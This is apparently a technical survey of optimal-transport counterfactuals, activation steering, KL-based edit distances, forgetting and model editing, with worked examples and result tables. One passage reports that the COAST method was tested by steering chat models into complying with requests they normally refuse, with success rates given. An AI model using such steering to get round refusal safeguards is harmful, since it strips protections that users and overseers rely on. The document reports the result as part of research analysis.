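In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) propose using transport in place of causal equations when these are unknown. For each pair of classes, they choose a transport plan between the observed distributions. Each row of the plan lists an input's possible counterparts and their probabilities. The plan from a class to itself must leave every input unchanged, and the plan from class B to class A must be the reverse of the plan from A to B. Random matching between different classes also meets these requirements, so they recommend the least-movement plan, which picks the closest alternatives and, in one dimension, preserves rank order.

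One example uses the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. Under the least-movement map, a man of 190 cm and 80 kg would have been 177 cm and 59 kg had he been a woman. That is more believable than a woman with his exact measurements, but nobody can check whether it is right for this man.

Their main theorem says when the answer is right. The causal map $T^*$ is the least-movement map under squared cost if:

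- the equations contain no loops;
- $z$ is independent of the background $u$, and nothing in $x$ causes $z$;
- for each $z$, different backgrounds give different values of $x$;
- the distributions have densities and finite variances;
- $T^*$ is the gradient of a convex function.

The proof takes two steps. Since $u$ has the same distribution in both classes, recomputing the source with $z = 1$ produces exactly the target distribution, so $T^*$ is a transport map. By Brenier's theorem, only one transport map is the gradient of a convex function, and it is the least-movement map. (The theorem on affine drifts in domain adaptation is a close relative for finite samples.)

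Linear models with additive noise satisfy the last condition. If

$$x = Mx + wz + b + u,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how the coordinates of $x$ affect one another, then solving for $x$ gives $T^*(x) = x + (I-M)^{-1}w$. Every input moves by the same vector, so the difference of means recovers the counterparts without anyone knowing $M$ or $w$. The condition also holds when the behaviour rescales all coordinates by one positive factor and adds a shift.

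De Lara and colleagues compared a linear causal model with the least-movement map on law students' exam scores and earlier grades. The two methods gave broadly similar counterparts, although the linear model pushed some grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither method gives the true counterparts.

### Do activations meet the conditions?

The requirement that there be no loops is met, because text determines activations and each layer feeds the next. The requirement for densities is a technicality. Texts form a countable set, so their activations are separate points, which have a density only if we imagine them slightly blurred.

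The independence assumption is plausible for gender or ethnicity, which a person's exam scores do not cause, but it is a serious problem for typical steering data. Topic and length influence whether a sentence is toxic, and toxic and harmless examples often come from different sources. The background then differs between the two sets, so even a map that reproduced the target distribution perfectly would not be the causal map. Assigning the behaviour at random would fix this, for example by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether to request a rude or a polite answer.

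Invertibility is also doubtful. Averaging over a sentence's tokens loses much of their order, so different sentences can have the same activation. An insult can also be made polite in many ways. In such cases an input has a distribution of possible counterparts, and a map can give at best one of them.

The requirement that $T^*$ be the gradient of a convex function has the least support. It implies that the Jacobian of $T^*$ is symmetric: if raising one coordinate changes how far a second one moves, then raising the second must change how far the first one moves by the same amount. Nothing in how networks learn obviously enforces this symmetry.

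De Lara and colleagues give a simple mechanism that breaks the rule, in which switching $z$ adds $x_1^2$ to $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. The calculation is easier without the square, so suppose the behaviour adds $x_1$ to $x_2$, where $x_1$ is a sentence's emotional intensity and $x_2$ is its sarcasm, independent and both $N(0,1)$ in the source.

| | true counterpart | least-movement map |
|---|---|---|
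| $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1,\; x_1 + x_2)$ | $(0.89x_1 + 0.45x_2,\; 0.45x_1 + 1.34x_2)$ |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 1.34) |
| mean squared movement | 1 | 0.53 |

The behaviour has no effect on intensity, but the least-movement map changes intensity. It also moves the sentence at (0, 1), which should have stayed where it was. Minimising movement halves the mean squared movement here, but it causes a side effect.

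### How much unpaired data leaves open

On a line, if the mechanism is smooth and invertible, only two maps fit the data, one that keeps the order and one that reverses it. With more coordinates, there are far more. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) prove in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* that the maps consistent with the data are exactly those that first shuffle the source without changing its distribution and then apply the true map. If the density is smooth and positive everywhere, and nothing more is known about the inputs, some such shuffle carries any given point to any other. So for any activation, every point in the space is its counterpart under some mechanism that fits both distributions perfectly.

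Perfect concept erasure does not determine where each input should end up either. In Saillenfest's account of MUtE, an ideal eraser sends an activation and its counterpart to the same erased value, so choosing an eraser means choosing the counterparts. For the two distributions above, consider two erasers that leave source points alone. One sends a target point $y$ to $2y - 4$, and the other sends it to $4 - 2y$. Both make the classes identical and are invertible within each class, but the first makes $2 + 0.5x$ the counterpart of $x$, while the second makes it $2 - 0.5x$. Saillenfest's preference for fixed shifts is therefore an additional assumption about the counterparts, and Saillenfest warns that many real factors interact in more complicated ways.

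This freedom can be abused. De Lara and colleagues prove that if a classifier selects equal shares of every group, there is always some transport plan under which it treats each person the same as their counterpart. A company could choose the plan after seeing the classifier and declare the classifier fair to individuals. They conclude that anyone who uses such a plan must be able to justify it.

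### What could settle it

A pair consists of an input and its known counterpart. In the one-dimensional example, a single pair is enough to tell the two mechanisms apart, because the counterpart of $x = 1$ is 2.5 under one and 1.5 under the other. Such pairs do not exist for people, but an editor can often make them for a language model. For example, the editor can write a polite version of an insult and run the model on it. The resulting activation is the counterpart, at least for that rewrite.

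Saillenfest's biographies with swapped gendered words provide such pairs. Converting the swapped biographies' embeddings back into text gave the right gender for 98 per cent of gendered words and an overlap score of 78.7 with the swapped text. The score is below 100 because the conversion loses information. MiMiC's edited embeddings gave only 65 per cent and 60.5, so they are some way from the swapped biographies' embeddings.

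Changing the background can identify counterparts, but randomising the behaviour does not, because it reveals only the two distributions. If an editor raises $u$ by 1 in both classes, say by asking for more formal text, the target mean rises by 0.5 under one of the two mechanisms and falls by 0.5 under the other.

Labels work similarly if they carry information about the background. Braun and colleagues use an HIV trial that randomly assigned 532 patients to one drug and 522 to that drug plus another, and counted two types of immune cell after 20 weeks. They sorted patients into nine groups by their cell counts before treatment. A correct map must turn the outcomes under one treatment into the outcomes under the other within every group, as well as overall.

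A map built from least-movement maps passed this test ($p = 0.90$), but so did two alternative maps that match the measurements one after the other. A reflected version, which fits the overall distributions just as well, failed with $p$ below $10^{-140}$. The test also rejected rotations of 30 degrees or more, but not those of 10 degrees or less. It can exclude large errors but could not distinguish between the three plausible maps, which gave similar predictions. It compares only group averages, and it assumes that the earlier counts affect the outcome only through the patient's underlying condition.

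Topic tags could serve the same purpose in steering. In the four-sentence example from the second section, checking the match within each topic would have revealed that football and politics were swapped. The check is fair only if toxic and harmless sentences on the same topic have otherwise similar backgrounds.

For text that a model generates, the background also includes the random draws that pick each word. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes each draw as adding random noise to every possible word's score and picking the word with the highest total. When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's usual probabilities. The method infers noise that could have produced an existing sentence, then runs the edited model with the same noise to see what it would have written instead. Which new sentence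 is paired with the original depends on the assumed form of the noise, even if all the probabilities before and after the edit are known. The researchers defend that form mainly by its long use in models of human choice.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to GPT2-XL after an edit that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. In one sentence, the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre; in its counterpart, it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. They count such changes as evidence that the edit was not minimal. But a Louvre in Rome might well have had a different founder, and a counterfactual lets consequences change while keeping the causes fixed.

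### Changing the activation or changing its history

"If only the behaviour differed" can also mean two things. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a factory where one signal stops two production lines, and both have stopped. Whether line B would have kept running if line A had depends on why A kept running. If A is forced to run, the signal stays on and B stays stopped. If A kept running because the signal never came, B would have kept running too. Philosophers call the second reading a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes what happened earlier and leaves the mechanisms intact.

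Steering forces the activation to a new value, whereas a polite rewrite changes the text that produces the activation. Forcing can create states that no history could have produced. Liu and colleagues simulated three systems and found that the probability of an intervention's outcome being possible under the original equations was 100 per cent in one, 88 per cent in another and 0 per cent in the third.

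Liu and colleagues' method applies least movement to the background factors. Suppose an instrument shows $x = u^2 = 4$, where $u$ is a background factor that is either 2 or −2. To explain how the instrument could have shown 9, the method moves 2 to 3 and −2 to −3, the nearest values that give 9. A variant also requires the background factors to remain independent of one another, which can change the answer. Liu and colleagues call the preference for small background changes a modelling choice, and they assume that the equations and the distribution of $u$ are known. For a language model, the network's computations are the equations from text to activation, but someone editing the model would still need a distribution over texts and a way to measure the distance between them.

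### A default or an assumption?

Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *Conservative Inference for Counterfactuals*, treat least movement as a default. They accept that the data cannot identify the counterparts, and choose the pairing that makes a treatment's effect as small as the two distributions allow. In the example with $2 \pm 0.5x$, the mean squared effect lies between 4.25 and 6.25 whatever the true pairing, and the least-movement map gives the lower limit. This is a sound way to avoid overstating an effect, but it does not make the pairing likely. If both mechanisms were equally probable, guessing the least-movement counterpart would give a mean squared error of 0.5, while guessing 2 for every input would give 0.25.

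Other papers assume that least movement describes how outcomes actually arise. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) assumes that each $f_z$ is the least-movement map from the background to the outcomes. Given the background's distribution, the data then determine every counterpart. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) also applies least movement to the map from the unobserved causes to the outcome, instead of the map between the two observed distributions.

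The difference matters once there are three classes. True counterparts are consistent, so going from insults to criticism and then to praise must end where the direct route from insults to praise does. Direct least-movement maps often violate this in two or more dimensions, and an editor can check for it without paired examples. If the two routes end in different places, at least one of the maps is not causal. Passing through a shared background removes the inconsistency, but Braun and colleagues show that the counterparts then depend on the distribution assumed for the background.

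De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also state that the resulting map between outcomes never reverses directions, in the sense of the first section's inequality. This does not follow in more than one dimension. Let $f_0(u) = (u_1,\; 0.1u_2)$ and $f_1(u) = (2u_1 + u_2,\; u_1 + u_2)$. Both are least-movement maps. The map between outcomes leaves the origin in place and sends $(-2, 1)$ to $(6, 8)$. The inner product of those two vectors is −4, which violates the inequality.

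Someone who only wants a small edit can use least movement as a default, but that doesn't justify claiming that each sentence kept its own content. That claim requires the causal assumption, which could be tested directly on a few hundred rewritten sentences held out from fitting the map.

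## Which kind of distance should an edit keep small?

Which edit counts as smallest depends on how the editor measures movement. Suppose a score for the target behaviour equals $x_1 + x_2$ and has to rise by 1, while another ability depends on $10x_2$. The shortest move in ordinary distance is (0.5, 0.5), which shifts the other ability's readout by 5. Now weight squared movement by 1 in $x_1$ and by 100 in $x_2$, to reflect how strongly the ability depends on $x_2$. The shortest move under this weighted distance is about (0.99, 0.01). It shifts the ability's readout by only 0.1, although it is 40 per cent longer in ordinary distance.

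One formula gives both answers. If a move $\delta$ costs $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ and has to raise the score $q\cdot\delta$ by $\rho$, the cheapest move is

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1}q}.$$

In the example, $q = (1,1)$ and $\rho = 1$. The matrix $G$ is the identity for ordinary distance and $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ for weighted distance.

Existing transport theory also covers weighted distances. Multiplying every activation by the square root of $G$ turns the weighted distance into the ordinary one, so an editor can rescale the activations, find the least-movement map and undo the rescaling. The difference of means and LEACE are the same under any weighting. Weights matter when the editor has more freedom, as in the example, where many different moves raise the score by 1.

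### Weights from the features an edit disturbs

Tam Nguyen and colleagues propose one way of choosing the weights in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They treat each feature that the model represents, such as formality or topic, as a direction $f$ in activation space. An edit from $h$ to $x$ changes that feature by $f\cdot(x-h)$. They define collateral damage as the average squared change over all features other than the target:

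$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ plays the part of $G$. Moving in a direction that many features share is expensive.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from activations. At each place they edit, they collect activations for 100,000 tokens of web text, scale each one to length 1 and average $hh^\top$, which gives the second-moment matrix of the scaled activations. With this $\Sigma$, a move counts as longer if it goes in a direction where ordinary activations have large components. The method therefore assumes that the directions activations often point in are also the ones that matter to the rest of the model.

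An editor who mainly worries about pushing activations to values the model has never seen might choose the opposite weights, which penalize movement most in directions where activations hardly vary. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean zero and average squares of 1 and 100 in ordinary text. Second-moment weights give the move (0.99, 0.01), as before. The inverse weights give (0.01, 0.99), which shifts the other ability's readout by 9.9. Both choices sound cautious, but in this case the inverse weights cause a hundred times the side effect.

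Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, also keeps each activation's length fixed. With $h$, $x$ and the steering direction $d$ all scaled to length 1, it solves

$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; d\cdot x = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the desired angle between $x$ and $d$. If $d$ is the north pole of a globe, the permitted points form a circle of latitude. Plain rotation takes the shortest path from $h$ to that circle. COAST starts where plain rotation ends and moves along the circle to reduce the damage.

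For example, let $h = (1,0,0)$, $d = (0,0,1)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Plain rotation gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the only other feature is $x_2 + x_3$, the rotation raises it by 0.6. The point (0.53, −0.6, 0.6) has the same length and the same alignment with $d$, but leaves the feature at zero. It is 0.97 from $h$, while the rotated activation is 0.63 away.

COAST reduces to plain rotation when the damage depends only on how far the activation moves. This happens if features point evenly in all directions, which makes $\Sigma$ a multiple of the identity. Plain rotation is also the best choice if the other features are all perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to $d$ and the editor wants to limit the largest possible change in any of them.

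Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four chat models towards complying with requests that they would normally refuse. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This correlation may not depend on the weights, because the edits varied in strength. Stronger steering would increase almost any measure of movement while lowering accuracy, so ordinary distance might correlate just as well. Comparing COAST with plain rotation is a better test of the weights. The table gives first the share of requests on which steering succeeded and then benchmark accuracy, both averaged over a range of strengths.

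| | plain rotation | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% / 65.95% | 52.1% / 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% / 60.10% | 54.8% / 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% / 71.41% | 6.9% / 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% / 71.88% | 19.5% / 72.17% |

The largest difference in accuracy, 0.33 percentage points, corresponds to about two of the 600 test questions. The experimental set-up may have hidden a larger benefit from COAST. Nguyen and colleagues prove that COAST finds the least damaging edit if it follows the circle until it converges, but in their experiments they took a single step from the plain rotation. They also scaled each token's target by its original alignment with $d$, so tokens nearly perpendicular to $d$ hardly moved under either method.

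### Distance between outputs

An editor can also ignore activations and measure how much the model's output changes. The usual measure is KL divergence, which unbalanced transport also uses. If the original model gives a reply $y$ probability $p(y)$ and the edited model gives it $q(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two models give every reply the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

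For small edits, KL divergence amounts to another weighted distance. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector $u$ to the activation just before the model's last step, where a matrix $W$ turns the activation into a score for every possible next token. They show that for small $u$

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,u^\top F u = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim p}\big[(Wu)_i\big].$$

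The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, and the right-hand side is half the variance of the changes in score, with each token weighted by its probability before the edit. Raising every score by the same amount gives a value of zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one token's score by 0.2 gives about 0.005 nats if that token had a probability of 50 per cent, and about 250 times less if it had a probability of 0.1 per cent.

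Ordinary distance still gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. Entesari and colleagues prove that the divergence for one token is at most $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|u\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. Like the Lipschitz bound, this bound is set by the worst direction and may be loose for all the others. The Fisher approximation is more accurate for small edits but has no guarantee for large ones.

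For large changes, transport and KL divergence can disagree completely. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's replies to some prompt are acceptable, and an editor keeps only those, in their original proportions. Each acceptable reply becomes ten times as likely, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln 10 = 2.30 \text{ nats}.$$

If a model gives acceptable replies 10 per cent of the time, an edit can remove the other replies and scale up the probabilities of the acceptable ones by the same factor. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no other distribution over acceptable replies has a lower KL divergence from the original. That divergence is 2.30 nats whether the acceptable replies differ from the rest by one comma or have nothing in common with them. Transport distance also depends on how far apart the two kinds of reply are. If their activations lie 1 unit apart, moving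 90 per cent of the probability mass gives an average distance of 0.9, and if they lie 100 units apart, the average is 90.

If points spread evenly between 0 and 1 all shift by 0.001, the transport cost is only 0.001, but the KL divergence is infinite because one point in a thousand now lies where the original distribution had none. KL divergence heavily penalises an output the original model never gave, even if it closely resembles a common one. KL divergence seems the more natural measure when a model needs to choose more carefully among replies it already gives, while transport is more natural when a slight variation on an existing reply should count as a slight change.

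A small KL divergence also limits changes in other readouts, without any Lipschitz constant. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider every model within a KL divergence $\rho$ of the original and ask how low the average of a readout $r$ can fall. For small $\rho$, the largest drop is about

$$\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

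The variance is over the original model's replies, so a readout that varies little among them can fall only slightly. With $\rho = 0.02$, the share of correct answers can drop by at most about 10 percentage points if it starts at 50 per cent, and by about 6 if it starts at 90. At 2.30 nats the limit is more than 100 points, so the formula is useless. The formula also covers only the prompts on which the editor has measured the KL divergence.

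### Does KL divergence predict what a model forgets?

The main evidence for KL divergence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. Each comparison covered dozens of runs with different settings, and they measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities.

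The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, accounted for much of this difference. In the language models, a quadratic curve based on KL divergence alone explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting. To compare KL divergence with other measures, the researchers trained a small network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0 or 8. This left many equally accurate solutions. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone, in about 500 runs per method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

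| measure of change | variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL, base model to fine-tuned model | 96% |
| KL, the other way round | 93% |
| total variation between outputs | 80% |
| weights, best of three norms | 58% |
| activations, Euclidean distance | 55% |

(Total variation is the most by which the probability of any set of outputs changes.)

Euclidean distance between activations did poorly here, which counts against the least-movement hypothesis. But fine-tuning changes the whole network, so later layers can adapt to new activations in earlier ones. Steering leaves the later layers unchanged, so the distance an activation moves may matter more.

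Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on the KL divergence directly. They found which correct digit labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, and used those labels for supervised training. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes only from a three-layer network.

They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model. Keeping only the successful samples gives the distribution in the 10 per cent example, which is the closest to the current model in KL divergence among those that always succeed. Each training step moves the model towards this distribution, and the next step starts from the updated model. They prove that under suitable conditions this process converges to the successful model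 with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. One condition restricts the shape of the set of distributions the model can represent, and they acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet it. The process in the theorem also minimises KL divergence in one direction, while divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting better.

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning also penalises failed answers. To separate the effect of this penalty from that of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions, covering every combination of on-policy or off-policy data with or without failed answers. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with less KL divergence and less forgetting.

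Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and that on-policy data is the main reason. Supervised training caused almost as little forgetting when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation with a simplified model that has one component for old knowledge and one for new. At the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective, the old component keeps its correct share of the probability.

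But Chen and colleagues doubt that KL divergence determines forgetting. In their experiments the correlation between the two was only 0.52. Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks at a KL divergence of 3.0 when it learned exam questions from its own initial answers, but only 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 when it learned them from a larger model's answers. Comparisons across tasks are less reliable, but they show a larger difference. Llama-3.2-1B lost 26.2 points at a KL divergence of 61 after supervised training on following instructions, but none at 71 after reinforcement learning on number puzzles.

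Reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting too. *CFA* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that lost between 25 and 39 per cent on its worst-affected benchmark after reinforcement learning on medical questions or puzzles, but only 1 to 2 per cent after training on navigation. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test prompts during reinforcement learning and finds that models lose the ability to solve some of them. An average over prompts can hide these losses.

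Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers measure the KL divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task's data limits how much the model forgets that task. Limiting the divergence on the new task's data can prevent forgetting only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task because a large model has too many old abilities to list. An editor who steers a model faces the same problem, since a small change in output on toxic prompts does not guarantee a small change on chemistry questions.

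The harm an edit does at a given KL divergence also depends on the starting model. Sabbaghi and colleagues safety-trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. They then changed the safety training to also reward models for staying safe under any later change within a limited KL divergence. Once fine-tuning had moved the models some distance, those with the modified training were safer than the others at the same KL divergence.

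### Protecting chosen inputs exactly

An editor can forbid movement in some directions instead of only penalizing it. In the opening example, as the weight on $x_2$ increases without limit, the smallest move under the weighted distance approaches (1, 0), which leaves the other ability's readout unchanged.

Some methods for editing a model's weights work this way. Suppose part of a layer turns an input vector $k$ into the output $Wk$, and an editor changes $W$ to $W + \Delta$ to correct a fact. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the inputs to protect, the null-space constraint requires

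$$\Delta K = 0.$$

To keep the layer's output the same for every protected input, the editor projects the change onto the directions perpendicular to all of those inputs. The output for any combination of protected inputs also stays the same.

For example, suppose the layer has a single output and the protected input is (1, 0). The output for a new input, (0.6, 0.8), has to rise by 1. The smallest weight change that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 but also raises the protected output by 0.6. The change (0, 1.25) is longer, but it makes the required correction without affecting the protected output.

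Weighting by second moments is better justified for an edit to a layer's parameters than for COAST's edit to activations. For a parameter edit, the average squared change in output over the protected inputs is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]\Delta^\top)$, so weighting by the inputs' second moments measures how much the edit disturbs the layer's output. For an activation edit, the same kind of matrix gives only a rough guess at which directions matter to later layers.

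If the editor protects so many inputs that they span every direction, the constraint permits no change at all. Practical methods therefore use an approximate null space, which includes directions where the protected inputs have only small components. *BetaEdit* (2026) shows that protected knowledge leaks through this approximation and that the damage becomes catastrophic over long sequences of edits. For example, if every edit shifts a protected output by 0.001, then 10,000 edits shift it by 10 if the shifts all point the same way, and by about 0.1 if their directions are random. BetaEdit adds a penalty on the leakage and another that accounts for earlier edits. With both, models kept their general abilities through as many as 10,000 successive edits, where earlier methods usually collapse.

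### Two distances on the same edit

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*. They extend the Fisher weights from the end of the network to its intermediate layers, where editors usually steer. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how a small change at the edited layer affects the final activation. The weights at the edited layer are then

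$$G = J^\top F J,$$

and the formula at the start of this section gives the edit that changes the output least for a required change in the target score. Replacing $G$ with the identity gives the shortest edit in ordinary distance for the same purpose.

Wang and colleagues used both versions to change verb forms, for example to make a model prefer "runs" to "run". They adjusted the strength of each edit until both gave the new form the same probability, then measured the KL divergence over all words unrelated to the change. The table compares the shortest edit with the Fisher-weighted one.

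| | disturbance from the shortest edit, relative to the Fisher-weighted edit (median) | cases in which the Fisher-weighted edit disturbed less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 times | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 times | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 times | 87% |

At equal effect, the shortest edit usually disturbed other predictions more than the Fisher-weighted edit did. But the experiment scores edits by KL divergence, which the Fisher weights are designed to reduce. It therefore confirms that the approximation works at realistic strengths, but doesn't show that the edited model is better at arithmetic or factual recall. The more accurate weights also take a lot of compute. On the two larger models, each edit required a few hundred partial runs of the network.

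COAST's comparison with plain rotation tests separate abilities, but its weights come from activations instead of outputs, and it showed almost no difference. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many distances on the same runs, but those runs retrained a small network. None of these studies makes the same behavioural change in three ways, with a transport map that minimises ordinary distance, weighted distance or KL divergence, and then tests all three edits on abilities that were not used to choose them.

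## What happens to inputs and abilities the edit was not meant to touch?

A least-movement map minimises average movement over the source distribution. A model in use also receives other inputs, such as polite messages, tax questions and computer code, and the theory does not limit how far the map moves them. Brenier's theorem does not determine the map where the source distribution has no mass.

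The first section's map, $2 + 0.5x$, turns $N(0,1)$ into $N(2, 0.25)$. An input at 2 needs no edit because it is already at the target mean, but the map moves it to 3, two target standard deviations above that mean. Such errors add up because harmless inputs usually far outnumber toxic ones. If 1 per cent of inputs come from the toxic source distribution and the rest from the harmless target distribution, 96 per cent of the total squared movement falls on inputs that needed no edit.

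A fixed vector would do worse here, since adding the difference of means sends the input at 2 to 4. Between Gaussians on a line, the least-movement map moves the target mean by

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

while the fixed vector moves it by $m_1 - m_0$. The map is therefore gentler on harmless inputs when the target is narrower than the source, and harsher when it is wider. For a target of $N(2, 4)$ the map is $2 + 2x$, which sends an input at 2 all the way to 6.

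### Choosing which inputs to edit

Singh and colleagues define their edits only for the source class. In use, the inputs are unlabelled, so the editor needs a rule to guess their class. For the biographies, they trained a small neural network that identified gender correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. For toxicity, picking the class with the nearer mean worked better than a trained classifier. They also tried editing every activation in GPT-2 large, without a rule. The last column gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

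| | toxic share | perplexity of output | perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| difference of means, selective | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| difference of means, everywhere | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, selective | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| MiMiC, everywhere | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Editing everywhere removed more toxicity with both methods. With the difference of means, it hardly affected ordinary text, but with MiMiC it more than doubled the perplexity. This is probably because the fixed vector moves every input the same distance, while MiMiC also multiplies by a matrix and so can move inputs farther when they are farther from the source mean, as encyclopedia text may be when the source is toxic comments.

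A yes-or-no rule has its own drawbacks. In the one-dimensional example, where the boundary between the two means is at 1, the rule misses 16 per cent of source inputs and edits 2 per cent of target inputs. It also sends 0.99 to about 2.5 and leaves 1.01 in place, so two nearly identical inputs end up far apart and the map no longer preserves their order.

AcT applies its map only to values within the range of the source examples. This is a cruder safeguard, meant for extreme values, where a few hundred sentences give a poor estimate of the map. Rodríguez and colleagues tested ranges from the middle fifth of the source values up to no limit. With the linear map, the full observed range removed the most toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by less than 1, and removing the limit raised perplexity further. But harmless values often lie inside the toxic range, where the limit doesn't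 protect them. A few hundred draws from $N(0,1)$ span roughly −3 to 3, so the limit would not protect the input at 2, or about 98 per cent of the target distribution.

### A strength for every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no rule with a gradual one. Their method, DSAS, needs a third set of examples, the control set, which contains inputs that the edit should leave alone. At each layer they fit a logistic regression that separates source from control sentences. Its output for a token's activation $t$ is a number $h(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the edit becomes

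$$(1-h(t))\,t + h(t)\,T_\lambda(t).$$

If $h$ is 0.1 for the input at 2, a full-strength edit moves it to 2.1 instead of 3.

The control set can be the same as the target set when the target is harmless text in general, but it has to differ when the target is narrow. For example, an editor who wants the model to replace insults with refusals still wants it to answer questions about cooking.

DSAS works with any underlying edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted it to 32 toxic sentences and 32 control sentences, then tested it on the TET prompts used earlier to test LinEAS. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU by more than 3 per cent, followed by the MMLU score.

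| | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 25.5% / 60.8 | 18.5% / 53.1 | 29.4% / 74.2 |
| CAA | 13.7% / 60.0 | 4.5% / 51.8 | 14.2% / 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% / 59.8 | 3.5% / 51.8 | 9.8% / 73.0 |
| LinEAS | 9.8% / 59.2 | 6.5% / 52.0 | 15.6% / 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% / 59.5 | 2.3% / 51.6 | 12.8% / 73.8 |

The gate removed more toxicity from every model, with a similar drop in MMLU score. Even CAA's fixed vector, when gated, left less toxicity than ungated LinEAS on all three models. In these tests, choosing when to edit mattered more than replacing the fixed vector with a map trained on Wasserstein distances. The comparison on Gemma is slightly uneven, because perplexity rose by nearly the full permitted amount with gated LinEAS and did not rise with ungated LinEAS.

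The gated edits worked best at strengths above 1, which seems odd for a transport map. This is because LinEAS fits its maps to sentence averages, while DSAS edits mainly the toxic tokens. Suppose one token in three is toxic and lies 3 units from where it should be. The sentence average is then off by only 1 unit. Shifting every token by 1 unit corrects the average but leaves the toxic token 2 units short and pushes the other two 1 unit too far. So even a map that matches the distribution of sentence averages exactly can be wrong for almost every token. On Gemma2-2B, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues estimate that toxic and harmless tokens lie 2.84 times as far apart as the averages of toxic and harmless sentences.

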